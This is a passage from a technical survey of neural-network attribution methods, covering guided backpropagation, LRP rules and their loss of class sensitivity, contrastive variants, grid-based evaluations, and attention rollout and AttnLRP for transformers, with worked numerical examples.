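Here $S(x; M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Given an ordinary picture of a 7, one task could be to identify the digit and another to detect whether half of it is missing. The test then compares $S(x; M_t)$ across tasks as well as with $S(x; M')$, whereas the original test makes only the comparison with the random network.

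The intuition behind the adjusted comparison is better than its formalism. The original test compares two maps of the same image, which already blocks the route through the image, so no confounding remains in the strict sense. The remaining problem is one of selection, because training may have no visible effect on the map in one task and an obvious effect in another. The adjusted comparison is also easy to pass, since a clear difference in a single task is normally enough to make the sum non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that it is too weak to distinguish between methods.

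They tried three tasks, with guided backpropagation in all of them and the gradient for comparison in the last two:

- **Missing halves.** They deleted the lower half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, its guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with an accuracy of 0.99. Both methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.
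- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two TinyImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two came from the five classes that could be the label. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to an accuracy of about 0.77, both methods highlighted only the espresso. For a random ResNet-18, and for the pretrained one before fine-tuning, the maps covered both pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores. Still, an edge detector would have marked both the digit and the shape in every case, so guided backpropagation does more than detect edges.

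### Learning the task in the lower layers

These results are compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation hardly reacts to the upper layers, because training on a new task can change every layer. A network trained to name the digit and ignore the rectangle can learn filters that respond strongly to pen strokes and weakly to long straight edges. Guided backpropagation redraws whatever activates the convolutional filters, so its map shows the digit even if the final layers don't affect the map.

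The z-plus rule can behave in the same way. When its map has the form $\lambda c$, retraining the whole network replaces the pattern $c$, while explaining another class changes only the factor $\lambda$. A digit classifier's map can therefore highlight the digit but not the rectangle, yet look the same for "3" and "8". Such a map shows what the network was trained to detect, which the user usually knows, but not why it predicted one class over another.

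None of the MNIST comparisons tests the upper layers separately, because the compared networks differ in every layer. Yona and Greenfeld do not state which layers they fine-tuned for the photographs.

Guided backpropagation maps can also change little when a network is retrained on a different task. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They fine-tuned all layers of two ResNet-50 networks on the same composite images, one with object labels and one with scene labels. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene network's, so a correct map should give the object much more weight in the object network. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and measured how much the object's average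 score differed between the networks. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the attribution maps, while guided backpropagation tended to give the object similar scores in both networks.

A second experiment used ten scene classifiers. The first was trained with a dog pasted into every image of one scene class, the second with the dog in two classes, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain the dog, the less it helps to identify the scene. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell accordingly, but the dog's edges stayed visible in every guided backpropagation map.

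The measure puts guided backpropagation at a disadvantage because the method's maps consist mostly of thin edges. The average over an object is already low, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts for less than Grad-CAM's fall from 0.6 to 0.5. But this doesn't explain why the edges remained visible. A more likely reason is that Yang and Kim started from networks trained on ImageNet, whose filters already responded to dogs and needed little change during fine-tuning. However, the espresso and baboon network also started from pretrained weights, and its maps did lose the irrelevant picture. How closely a guided backpropagation map follows the task seems to depend on how much training changes the lower layers.

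Maps from gradient-based methods can carry information about the task even across quite different networks. *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (2019) compared networks trained for different purposes on the same images, using the gradient, gradient times input and LRP-ε. Some pairs, such as a classifier of 1,000 object classes and a classifier of places, had much more similar maps than others, and these pairs also tended to transfer well to each other's tasks. Single images could be misleading, so the paper relies on averages over many images.

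### Two heads on one frozen network

A cleaner experiment would keep the lower layers fixed while changing the task. One could train a network on digits with added shapes until its activations contain information about both, then freeze it and attach two heads (separate sets of final layers), one trained to name the digit and the other the shape. Occluding each object in turn would test whether each head relies only on the object it names. If guided backpropagation depends mainly on the lower layers, its maps for the two heads should be nearly identical and show both objects. If the maps instead highlighted the digit for the digit head and the shape for the shape head, that explanation would be wrong.

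No published study seems to have run exactly this comparison. The closest is *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairs of linear heads on the same frozen networks. Both heads in a pair learned the same ImageNet classes and were about equally accurate, but they had different training objectives. One used the usual cross-entropy, which compares the classes with each other through the softmax. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

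LRP maps changed greatly when the head used binary cross-entropy. In a test with composites of several pictures, the share of positive relevance on the correct picture rose from 52% to 92% for one ResNet-50 and from 50% to 80% for another. For guided backpropagation, the share rose only slightly for most networks and not at all for one. The entropy of its maps fell by at most 0.24, compared with 0.85 to 2.01 for LRP. This fits the view that guided backpropagation largely ignores the upper layers, but its maps located the pictures poorly under either head, so other explanations are possible. The LRP result does not contradict the loss of rank, because Gairola and colleagues used a mixture of the ε and γ rules, which keep negative weights, rather than the z-plus rule.

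Their explanation for the LRP result also complicates the two-head experiment. The softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class doesn't change any prediction. Suppose a cat feature and a dog feature both have activation 1, and a head gives them weights (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Adding (0, 2) to both gives (1, 2) and (0, 3). The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the dog feature's contribution to the "cat" logit rises from 0 to 2 while the cat feature's stays at 1, so a map for "cat" now puts most of its relevance on the dog. Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent heads, and LRP put 65.7% of its relevance on the correct picture with one and 11.9% with the other.

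A map of a single logit can therefore differ between two heads that give the network the same decisions. Subtracting the "dog" contributions from the "cat" contributions removes this ambiguity, because the result is (1, −1) for both heads.

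## Asking about a different class in the same image

Changing only the target class, while keeping the network and image fixed, gives a more controlled comparison than retraining the network or randomising its weights, which alters many things at once. Every activation stays the same, so any difference between the two maps must come from the starting vector $v$.

Sixt and colleagues found that the rules that lose rank gave almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one. Their z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on VGG-16 differed by a total of 0.000371. Averaged over the 224×224 input pixels, that is about 7 billionths per pixel, or roughly 1/500,000 of one grey level on a screen.

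*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) had already reported the problem. Gu, Yang and Tresp applied the z-plus rule above the first layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each network, they computed one map for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical.

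Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity between maps for different classes to the rectifiers and pooling layers, because the same neurons receive non-zero relevance whatever the target class. But those neurons can receive different amounts of relevance for different classes. The vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), for example, are non-zero in the same places but give different maps. LRP-z also sends relevance only through active neurons, and its maps do depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues reject Gu and colleagues' explanation for this family of rules and attribute the similarity to the loss of rank.

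### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which computes one map $R$ for the target class and another, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for everything else:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

The second map starts from the target's logit, divided equally among all the other classes. Evidence that every class shares should cancel, leaving the pixels that favour the target.

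A single backward pass can do the same subtraction because the z-plus rule is linear in its starting vector. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) write contrastive LRP this way in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. With $N$ classes, the target class $k$ starts with relevance $f_k$, and every other class starts with $-f_k/(N-1)$.

They object that equal penalties treat a dog in the picture like a submarine that is nowhere in it. Their softmax-gradient LRP starts from the derivative of the target's probability $\hat y_k$ with respect to each logit:

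$$r_j = \begin{cases} \hat y_k (1 - \hat y_k) & j = k, \\ -\hat y_k\, \hat y_j & j \neq k. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and the remaining 998 classes 0.1 together. Scaled so that the target receives 1, the starting vectors for "cat" are:

| Method | Cat | Dog | Other 998 classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
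| Contrastive LRP | 1 | −0.001 | −0.999 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Zhang and colleagues had earlier made a similar change to excitation backprop, which uses the same matrices as the z-plus rule. Zhang and colleagues imagine a "non-elephant" neuron whose weights are those of the elephant neuron with every sign reversed. In the notation used here, the vector that leaves the last layer is

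$$u = (Z_n^+ - N_n^+)\, v ,$$

where $N_n^+$ is the z-plus matrix computed from the reversed weights. The last layer now has negative entries, but all the layers below keep their non-negative matrices. Gu and colleagues also tried this way of constructing the opposite class, and it performed about as well as their own on VGG-16.

### A small difference made visible

None of these three repairs changes the lower layers' product $C$. If $C$ had exactly rank 1 and its columns summed to 1, the two maps being subtracted would be identical. The displayed difference is the small remainder that has not yet converged, enlarged by rescaling.

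In the two-neuron network with $A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$, the z-plus vectors for "cat" and "dog" after five layers are (0.5725, 0.4275) and (0.5700, 0.4300). Subtracting the other class's vector leaves (0.0024, −0.0024) for "cat" and (−0.0024, 0.0024) for "dog". Setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest turns this difference of about a quarter of a percentage point into completely separate maps, (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

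The direction of this difference is correct, since the first pixel does favour "cat" slightly. The map helps a user see what separates the two classes, but anyone who reads it as the evidence for "cat" will wrongly conclude that the second pixel contributed nothing. In a larger network, the remainder can also lose its dependence on the class. If one pattern of differences fades more slowly than the others, it eventually dominates, and each class's contrastive map shows either the positive or the negative part of that pattern.

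VGG-16 does not seem to have reached that stage. Gu and colleagues explained eight active neurons in its first fully connected layer, using a photograph of a toyshop as input. Ordinary LRP gave eight nearly identical maps. With reversed weights, the maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. They then covered the highest-scoring patch for each neuron and measured all eight activations again. The largest drop was often in the neuron whose map had scored that patch highest, so the enlarged differences were not just noise. They also found that many active neurons shared the same map.

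The subtraction cannot recover what the z-plus rule discards in the last layer. In the earlier two-input example, the contributions were +6 and −2 for "cat", and +6 and −5 for "dog". The z-plus rule sends all relevance to the first input for both classes, so if these are the only two classes, contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP both give blank maps. Contrastive excitation backprop gives (1, −1) for both classes, because it normalises the positive and negative contributions separately and loses their relative strength. LRP-z keeps the difference, giving (6, −2) for "cat" and (6, −5) for "dog".

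Sixt and colleagues accept that the contrastive methods increase class sensitivity but conclude that the underlying convergence remains. They point out that contrastive excitation backprop would become insensitive to the class again if the network had more fully connected layers below the modified one. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this by stopping at an intermediate convolutional layer, which leaves fewer matrices to multiply but gives a coarser map.

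### Better location, weaker faithfulness

In photographs of both zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal in question. Iwana and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with VGG-16 and 50,000 ImageNet images. They computed the map for the class with the second-highest probability, covered a small patch around the map's highest score, and measured that class's probability again.

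The runner-up's probability fell more with softmax-gradient LRP than with any other method compared. It rose with ordinary LRP, as it did when a random patch was covered. Ordinary LRP probably gave its highest score to the main object, so hiding part of that object helped the runner-up. Because of the softmax, this test favours methods that subtract the leading class, since avoiding the main object is enough to prevent such a rise. The rise is still clear evidence that the ordinary LRP map pointed to the wrong object.

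The repairs also fail on certain kinds of images. Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the target filled the whole picture or was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert. When the target was minor, the penalties for other classes outweighed its own relevance.

In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) compared the three versions of LRP on VGG-16. They measured the share of the map inside the object's bounding box on 500 images, and faithfulness on 2,000. One faithfulness test blurs all but the top-ranked half of the pixels and records the average percentage drop in the class's probability. The other gradually restores or blurs pixels in order of importance, and subtracts the area under the blurring curve from the area under the restoring curve.

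| Measure | LRP | Contrastive LRP | Softmax-gradient LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the box (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 25.5 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Restoring minus blurring (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Qiu and colleagues say the losses occurred because the repairs tended to remove parts of the target object. Softmax-gradient LRP sometimes gave the whole object negative relevance, which could make a user think the network had ignored it.

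The comparison is somewhat unfair to the repairs. In the first faithfulness test, Qiu and colleagues kept only pixels with positive scores, even if these made up less than half the image, so maps with many negative scores kept fewer pixels. The tests also barely penalize ordinary LRP for producing the same map for every class. Finally, a contrastive map correctly omits evidence that several classes share, but that evidence still supports the target, and without it the network may no longer classify the image as the target.

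### Mixing rules within one network

A composite rule changes the backward pass over several layers. It uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers and a positive or mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. If the lowest $m$ layers are convolutional and use the z-plus rule, the map is

$$R = \underbrace{Z_1^+ \cdots Z_m^+}_{\text{convolutional}} \; \underbrace{Z_{m+1} \cdots Z_n}_{\text{fully connected}} \; v\, f_k(x).$$

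In VGG-16, using LRP-z in the fully connected layers avoids the worst of the mixing, because it carries information about both channels and spatial positions through to the last convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues traced random relevance vectors through the network, the vectors did not align in the fully connected layers but began to align as soon as the positive rule was applied.

So the composite rule restores some rank, but only at a coarse scale. If the convolutional layers mixed the channels completely at each location without mixing locations, a 7×7 grid would leave 49 numbers that could vary with the class, one for each location, instead of one for the whole image. Each number would strengthen, weaken or reverse a fixed local pattern. In a real network, neighbouring kernels overlap, so fewer than 49 numbers vary independently.

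On ResNet-50, the composite rule uses LRP-z only for the one layer after global average pooling, then switches to the positive rule at the 7×7 grid. Sixt and colleagues found that it did not prevent global convergence in this network.

### Photographs arranged in a grid

In the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, a tester joins several photographs of different classes into one image and asks for a map of each class in turn. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used 2×2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The study extends their 2022 conference paper and adds LRP. For the photograph in tile $i$, the score is the share of positive relevance that falls on that tile:

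$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{tile } i} R_p^+}{\sum_{p} R_p^+}.$$

A perfect score is 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test also detects class insensitivity. If a method gives the same positive map for all four classes in a grid, its four scores add up to 1, so they average 0.25 wherever the relevance falls.

LRP scored well on VGG-19 and ResNet-152 whether Rao and colleagues computed the map at the input, a middle layer or the last convolutional layer. The other backpropagation methods, including the gradient, guided backpropagation and gradient times input, did poorly at the input. LRP's good scores seem to contradict the finding that LRP maps don't depend on the class, but the two results come from different LRP rules. Rao and colleagues used a composite, with LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, a special rule for pixel values in the first convolutional layer, and the z-plus rule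 in between.

A small calculation shows why this composite can find the right tile without recovering fine detail. Let the cat and the dog each occupy a tile of two pixels. Suppose that LRP-ε assigns +8 to the cat's tile and −3 to the dog's for the "cat" logit, and −2 and +6 for the "dog" logit. The z-plus rule then divides each amount within its tile in fixed proportions, say 0.7 to 0.3 for the cat and 0.6 to 0.4 for the dog:

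| Target class | Cat's tile | Dog's tile | Positive relevance on the right tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.6, 2.4 | −1.8, −1.2 | 100% |
| Dog | −1.4, −0.6 | 3.6, 2.4 | 100% |

Both maps get a perfect score, although the pattern inside each tile differs between the two classes only in magnitude and sign. GridPG cannot detect this because it adds up the relevance within a tile. A high score is evidence that the map highlights the right animal, but not that it shows which of the animal's features support the class.

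Rao and colleagues explain the result similarly. A rule that passes on only positive contributions preserves the signs set at the last layer, so the map at the input mostly repeats the location found at that layer. They tested this with the γ rule, which adds γ times each positive weight to that weight. At the input, LRP located the tiles poorly with γ at or below 0.01, but did well with γ at 0.1 or 0.25 and with the z-plus rule, the limit as γ grows. The settings closest to LRP-z, which preserve more information about the class, therefore got the lowest scores. In their maps, positive and negative values alternate between neighbouring pixels, and the score counts only the positive ones.

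That information is often still there under the noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred gradient-times-input maps for VGG-19, positive relevance was concentrated in the correct tile and negative relevance outside it. Blurred maps from integrated gradients outscored Grad-CAM at its usual layer. Blurring gradient times input did not help on ResNets or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which recentres activations between layers and so changes the signs of many contributions.

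The good result on ResNet-152 is harder to reconcile with the failure Sixt and colleagues reported on ResNet-50. Image size may explain part of the difference. The grids were 448 pixels wide, so the last convolutional layers had 14×14 locations, and neighbouring tile centres were seven locations apart. The three 3×3 convolutions at that stage cannot bring together relevance from two neighbouring centres. The next 36 operate on a 28×28 grid, where tile centres are 14 locations apart. If relevance moved through them as a random walk with equally likely steps, it would typically drift about five locations along each axis. Skip connections reduce the drift further. Two animals close together in an ordinary photograph would be a harder test, and the high scores on grids do not show that the composite would pass it.

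### Tiles that cannot affect the answer

GridPG assumes that the network uses only a class's own tile as evidence for that class, but this can be wrong. In one grid with two dog breeds, features of one dog influenced the logit for the other dog's breed, so a correct map would have highlighted both tiles.

Rao and colleagues therefore built two variants. In DiFull, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other photographs cannot influence its logit. In DiPart, the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, but each head uses only the locations corresponding to its own photograph, so other photographs can still have some influence across the borders. Both variants place photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the target.

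Grad-CAM failed this check at its usual layer. It computes one weight per channel for the whole grid, so it highlighted both corners although only one could affect the logit. The backpropagation methods were almost perfect on DiFull and nearly as good on DiPart.

These results provide little evidence about class sensitivity. Relevance cannot cross a connection with a weight of zero, so even a rule that has lost all information about the class will assign relevance only inside the connected tile. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good method.

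They also showed how to make the z-plus rule fail this test. They inserted a layer with two extra neurons that sum the activations from the disconnected tiles, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's output does not change for any image. Suppose the connected tile contributes 5 and the extra neurons contribute 95 and −95. The output is still 5, but the z-plus rule drops the −95 and assigns 95% of the relevance to tiles that have no influence on the output. LRP-z would send 95 and −95 back to the same activations, where they cancel.

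### Comparing the most important pixels

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, used a simple test on ordinary photographs. They computed maps for a network's two most probable classes, took the top 5% of pixels from each, and measured the share the maps had in common. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels. The researchers set a much more lenient standard, under which a method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%.

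The experiment tested Grad-CAM and four related methods that weight the channels or locations of a convolutional layer in other ways, none of which is an LRP method. It used four ImageNet classifiers and, for each, the images that the network classified correctly out of 1,000 drawn from the validation set.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
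| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Layer-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five existing methods failed in half of the 20 cases. When Williamson and colleagues moved from DenseNet's last convolution to the normalisation layer after it, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

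Loss of rank cannot be the cause here, because Grad-CAM does not propagate relevance through a long chain of non-negative matrices. The top two classes are often related, so some of the overlap may be correct. The test would be more informative if it also included pairs of unrelated classes.

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, modifies Grad-CAM's gradient. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the target logit with respect to the activations of the chosen layer, and $\bar g$ the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. CASE removes the part of $g_k$ that points along $\bar g$:

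$$g_k^{\perp} = g_k - \frac{\langle g_k, \bar g \rangle}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\, \bar g .$$

It then multiplies the remainder by the activations, drops negative values and enlarges the map to the size of the image. The remainder could be tiny if the two gradients were almost parallel. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no remainder smaller than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. That threshold is so low that a remainder of 1% would pass, even though it would have to be scaled up a hundredfold to match the original gradient.

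CASE succeeds in the overlap test partly by construction. Suppose two classes are each other's only contrast class, and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9. After the projection, the remainders have a cosine similarity of exactly −0.9 (ignoring $\epsilon$). The more similar the original gradients are, the more opposed the remainders become. Similarly, in a two-class network with equal logits, contrastive LRP produces two maps that are exact negatives of each other before it drops negative values. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that a contrastive method has found the right pixels.

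Williamson and colleagues hid each method's top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On ConvNeXt, the average fall was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for Ablation-CAM (0.170) and Layer-CAM (0.169). There were no significant differences on DenseNet or ResNet. On VGG-19, the fall was 0.132 for CASE, less than for Layer-CAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG-19, but their table gives Grad-CAM++ a smaller fall, 0.102. CASE thus made the maps for competing classes more distinct without doing much worse on this test, except on VGG-19. There, hiding evidence that the classes share may lower the probability more than hiding evidence that separates them.

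## Attention and relevance in transformers

Most of the measurements of lost rank and class sensitivity come from convolutional image classifiers. The networks now in widest use, including nearly all large language models, are transformers, which pass information between tokens by attention. In each attention layer, every token gives each token a weight, and a softmax makes these weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The token then receives the average of the tokens' value vectors under those weights. If $A$ holds the weights, with one row per receiving token, and $V$ holds the value vectors, the layer computes

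$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV .$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ contain two further vectors for each token, a query and a key, each of dimension $d$. The inner products of queries and keys determine the weights. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each block also has skip connections, normalisation and a feed-forward layer. In an image transformer, the tokens are patches of the image, and an extra classification token collects information for the classifier.

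Attention matrices have no negative entries, so a long product of them can lose rank. The other factors that a method multiplies into that product determine whether its attribution map still depends on the target.

### Attention rollout

The simplest method multiplies the attention matrices and nothing else. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention over its heads, add the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiply the results across $L$ layers:

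$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_l = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A_l .$$

Row $i$ of $R$ is the map for token $i$. For an image classifier, the user reads the row of the classification token.

Take two tokens and three layers with the same attention in each. The first token gives weights 0.7 and 0.3 to the two tokens, and the second gives 0.4 and 0.6, the same numbers as in the earlier two-neuron example. The table shows how much weight each token's map puts on the first token once the identity is included:

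| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Difference | Difference without the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Including the identity raises the factor per layer from 0.3 to 0.65, so the difference takes fourteen layers instead of five to shrink to 0.0024. The limit is the same with or without the identity.

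Rollout is insensitive to the class even before its rows converge. Its formula contains no logit, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical after a single layer. Convergence instead removes information about which token a map belongs to. A user who reads only the classification token's row would not notice that the rows had converged.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measured this convergence in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. It used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows of the rollout matrix. The coefficient is 1 if two rows do not overlap and 0 if all rows are equal. It was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty. Accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the convergence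 does not mean that the network itself had lost the information.

Biccari and colleagues also proved that the identity limits how much a single layer can contract. With $d$ tokens, the coefficient of one factor $\hat A_l$ is at least

$$\frac{d-2}{2(d-1)},$$

which is 0.493 for 72 tokens and approaches one half as $d$ grows. The measured coefficients fell by almost exactly half per added layer. That is the rate one would get if all tokens in a layer paid attention in the same proportions, because only the identity would then keep their maps apart. The measurements have one weakness for this purpose. Biccari and colleagues averaged the rollout matrices over the test set before computing the coefficient, and averaging can hide differences that exist for single inputs.

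The rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues does not guarantee convergence in every transformer, because attention matrices may not approach a limit from layer to layer. Biccari and colleagues point out that their bound does not guarantee convergence either. Tokens could overlap less and less in successive layers, as in the earlier case where the mixing faded out.

In language models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves. Suppose the second token divides its attention equally between itself and the first at every layer. With the identity matrix added, it keeps 0.75 of its weight at each layer, so after 32 layers only 0.0001 of that weight remains on the second token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased towards early tokens in such models and needs a correction.

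One of their own tests used a six-layer model without this restriction to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each sentence, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and measured the effect on the correct answer's probability. The rank correlation between these effects and the final-layer map was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. They also compared the maps with gradients on a small pretrained model fine-tuned for sentiment, where the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout can therefore find tokens that matter in a particular task, but neither test included an explanation of the other answer.

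*AtMan* (2023) tried to adapt rollout to generative models by appending the target text to the prompt and collecting attention from its positions. The resulting map depends on the target, but only as an additional input, because the method still does not use the output probabilities. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect.

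Rollout is still used for images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer while acknowledging that it does not explicitly discriminate between classes. The paper uses it as a direct readout of how the network routes information between patches, which is defensible. It would be a mistake to present the same map as the reason the network chose one defect class over another.

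### Weighting attention by the target's gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring the class into each factor of the product. They compute two arrays for every attention matrix: the gradient $\nabla A_l$ of the target logit with respect to the attention weights, and the relevance $R_l$ that an LRP pass from the target assigns to those weights. They multiply the two entry by entry, drop negative results and average over heads:

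$$\bar A_l = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}} \big( \nabla A_l \odot R_l \big)^+ .$$

The final map is again one row of the product of these matrices.

A later version replaces the relevance with the attention weight itself, which makes the effect easy to see. Suppose the classification token gives a cat patch and a dog patch a weight of 0.5 each, and the gradients of the "cat" logit with respect to these weights are 2 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 1 and −0.5. The method drops the negative product, so only the cat patch gets a score. If the gradients for the "dog" logit are −1 and 2, only the dog patch gets a score.

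All factors are still non-negative, but the theorem no longer implies that the maps coincide, because "cat" and "dog" now have different matrices. Each product could approach rank 1 with a different pattern for each class, or it may not come close to rank 1. The relevance in a layer sums to 1 over all heads and pairs of tokens, so the entries added to the identity are probably small. In that case, the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' contributions, and there is little repeated mixing. A drawback of this design is that the map cannot show evidence against the class.

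Chefer and colleagues tested class sensitivity with ViT-base, a standard vision transformer, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They computed one set of maps for the class the network predicted and another for the correct class. They then masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. They also repeated the test in the opposite order, where higher is better.

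| Method | Most relevant first: predicted, correct class | Least relevant first: predicted, correct class |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.94, 41.93 | 43.49, 43.49 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention layer | 19.64, 19.64 | 50.49, 50.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06, 33.56 | 41.52, 42.02 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03, 16.04 | 54.16, 55.04 |

Chefer and colleagues found that LRP's scores hardly changed when it explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, while their own method improved by about one point in both tests. One point understates the difference between their method's maps for the two classes, because the predicted and correct classes differ only when the network makes an error. LRP's maps may still have differed despite the similar average scores. But in pictures with two objects, Chefer and colleagues also found that LRP's maps looked similar for both classes, while their own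 method highlighted the right object each time.

The LRP baseline used the z-plus formula, so loss of rank is a likely cause. It could even explain the second row, where relevance passes through only a few layers. ViT-base has 768 channels per token, and the earlier estimate for random weights, $1.46/\sqrt{n}$, gives a factor of about 0.05 for each linear layer of that width. But skip connections carry some relevance past these layers, and Chefer and colleagues did not measure how the relevance vectors aligned.

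Their ablations suggest that most of the useful information is near the output. The score for masking the most relevant pixels first (lower is better) was 17.03 with the full product, 18.01 with only the last block, and 27.33 with a single block near the input. These comparisons used the predicted class, so they do not show which blocks make the maps class-sensitive.

### How AttnLRP handles attention

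Ordinary LRP rules cover layers that multiply activations by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and passes one of them through a softmax. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) derives rules for these operations from Deep Taylor Decomposition.

**Softmax.** Let $x_i$ be the scores that enter the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $R_i$ the relevance that arrives at each weight. The rule passes down

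$$x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big).$$

For attention scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1 and the second receives none, the scores receive 0.54 and −0.27. The second score's relevance is negative because raising that score would draw attention away from the first token. The scores' relevance adds up to 0.27, and a bias term absorbs the rest. Earlier methods distributed the full amount among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues found that, in a language model example, this inflated the relevance to about $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's values stayed between −4 and 4.

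The rule for the matrix product $AV$ assigns relevance to each term $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ in proportion to its contribution, then splits that relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. CP-LRP, an earlier method, assigns all of it to the value. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes through the softmax to the queries and keys.

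Relevance passes through normalisation layers unchanged. Doubling all the activations barely changes these layers' output, so gradient times input would sum to about zero and the bias would absorb nearly all the relevance.

AttnLRP treats negative relevance differently in language models and vision transformers. For language models, Achtibat and colleagues use the ε rule in linear layers, which keeps contributions of both signs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP can be implemented as gradient times input by changing only the nonlinear operations. The matrices therefore have mixed signs, as under LRP-z, and the theorem does not predict a loss of rank. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found the ε rule too noisy and used the γ rule instead, which approaches the z-plus rule as γ increases.

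They measured faithfulness by replacing tokens or image regions in order of relevance, and took the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant first. For SQuAD, they measured how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Higher is better in every column:
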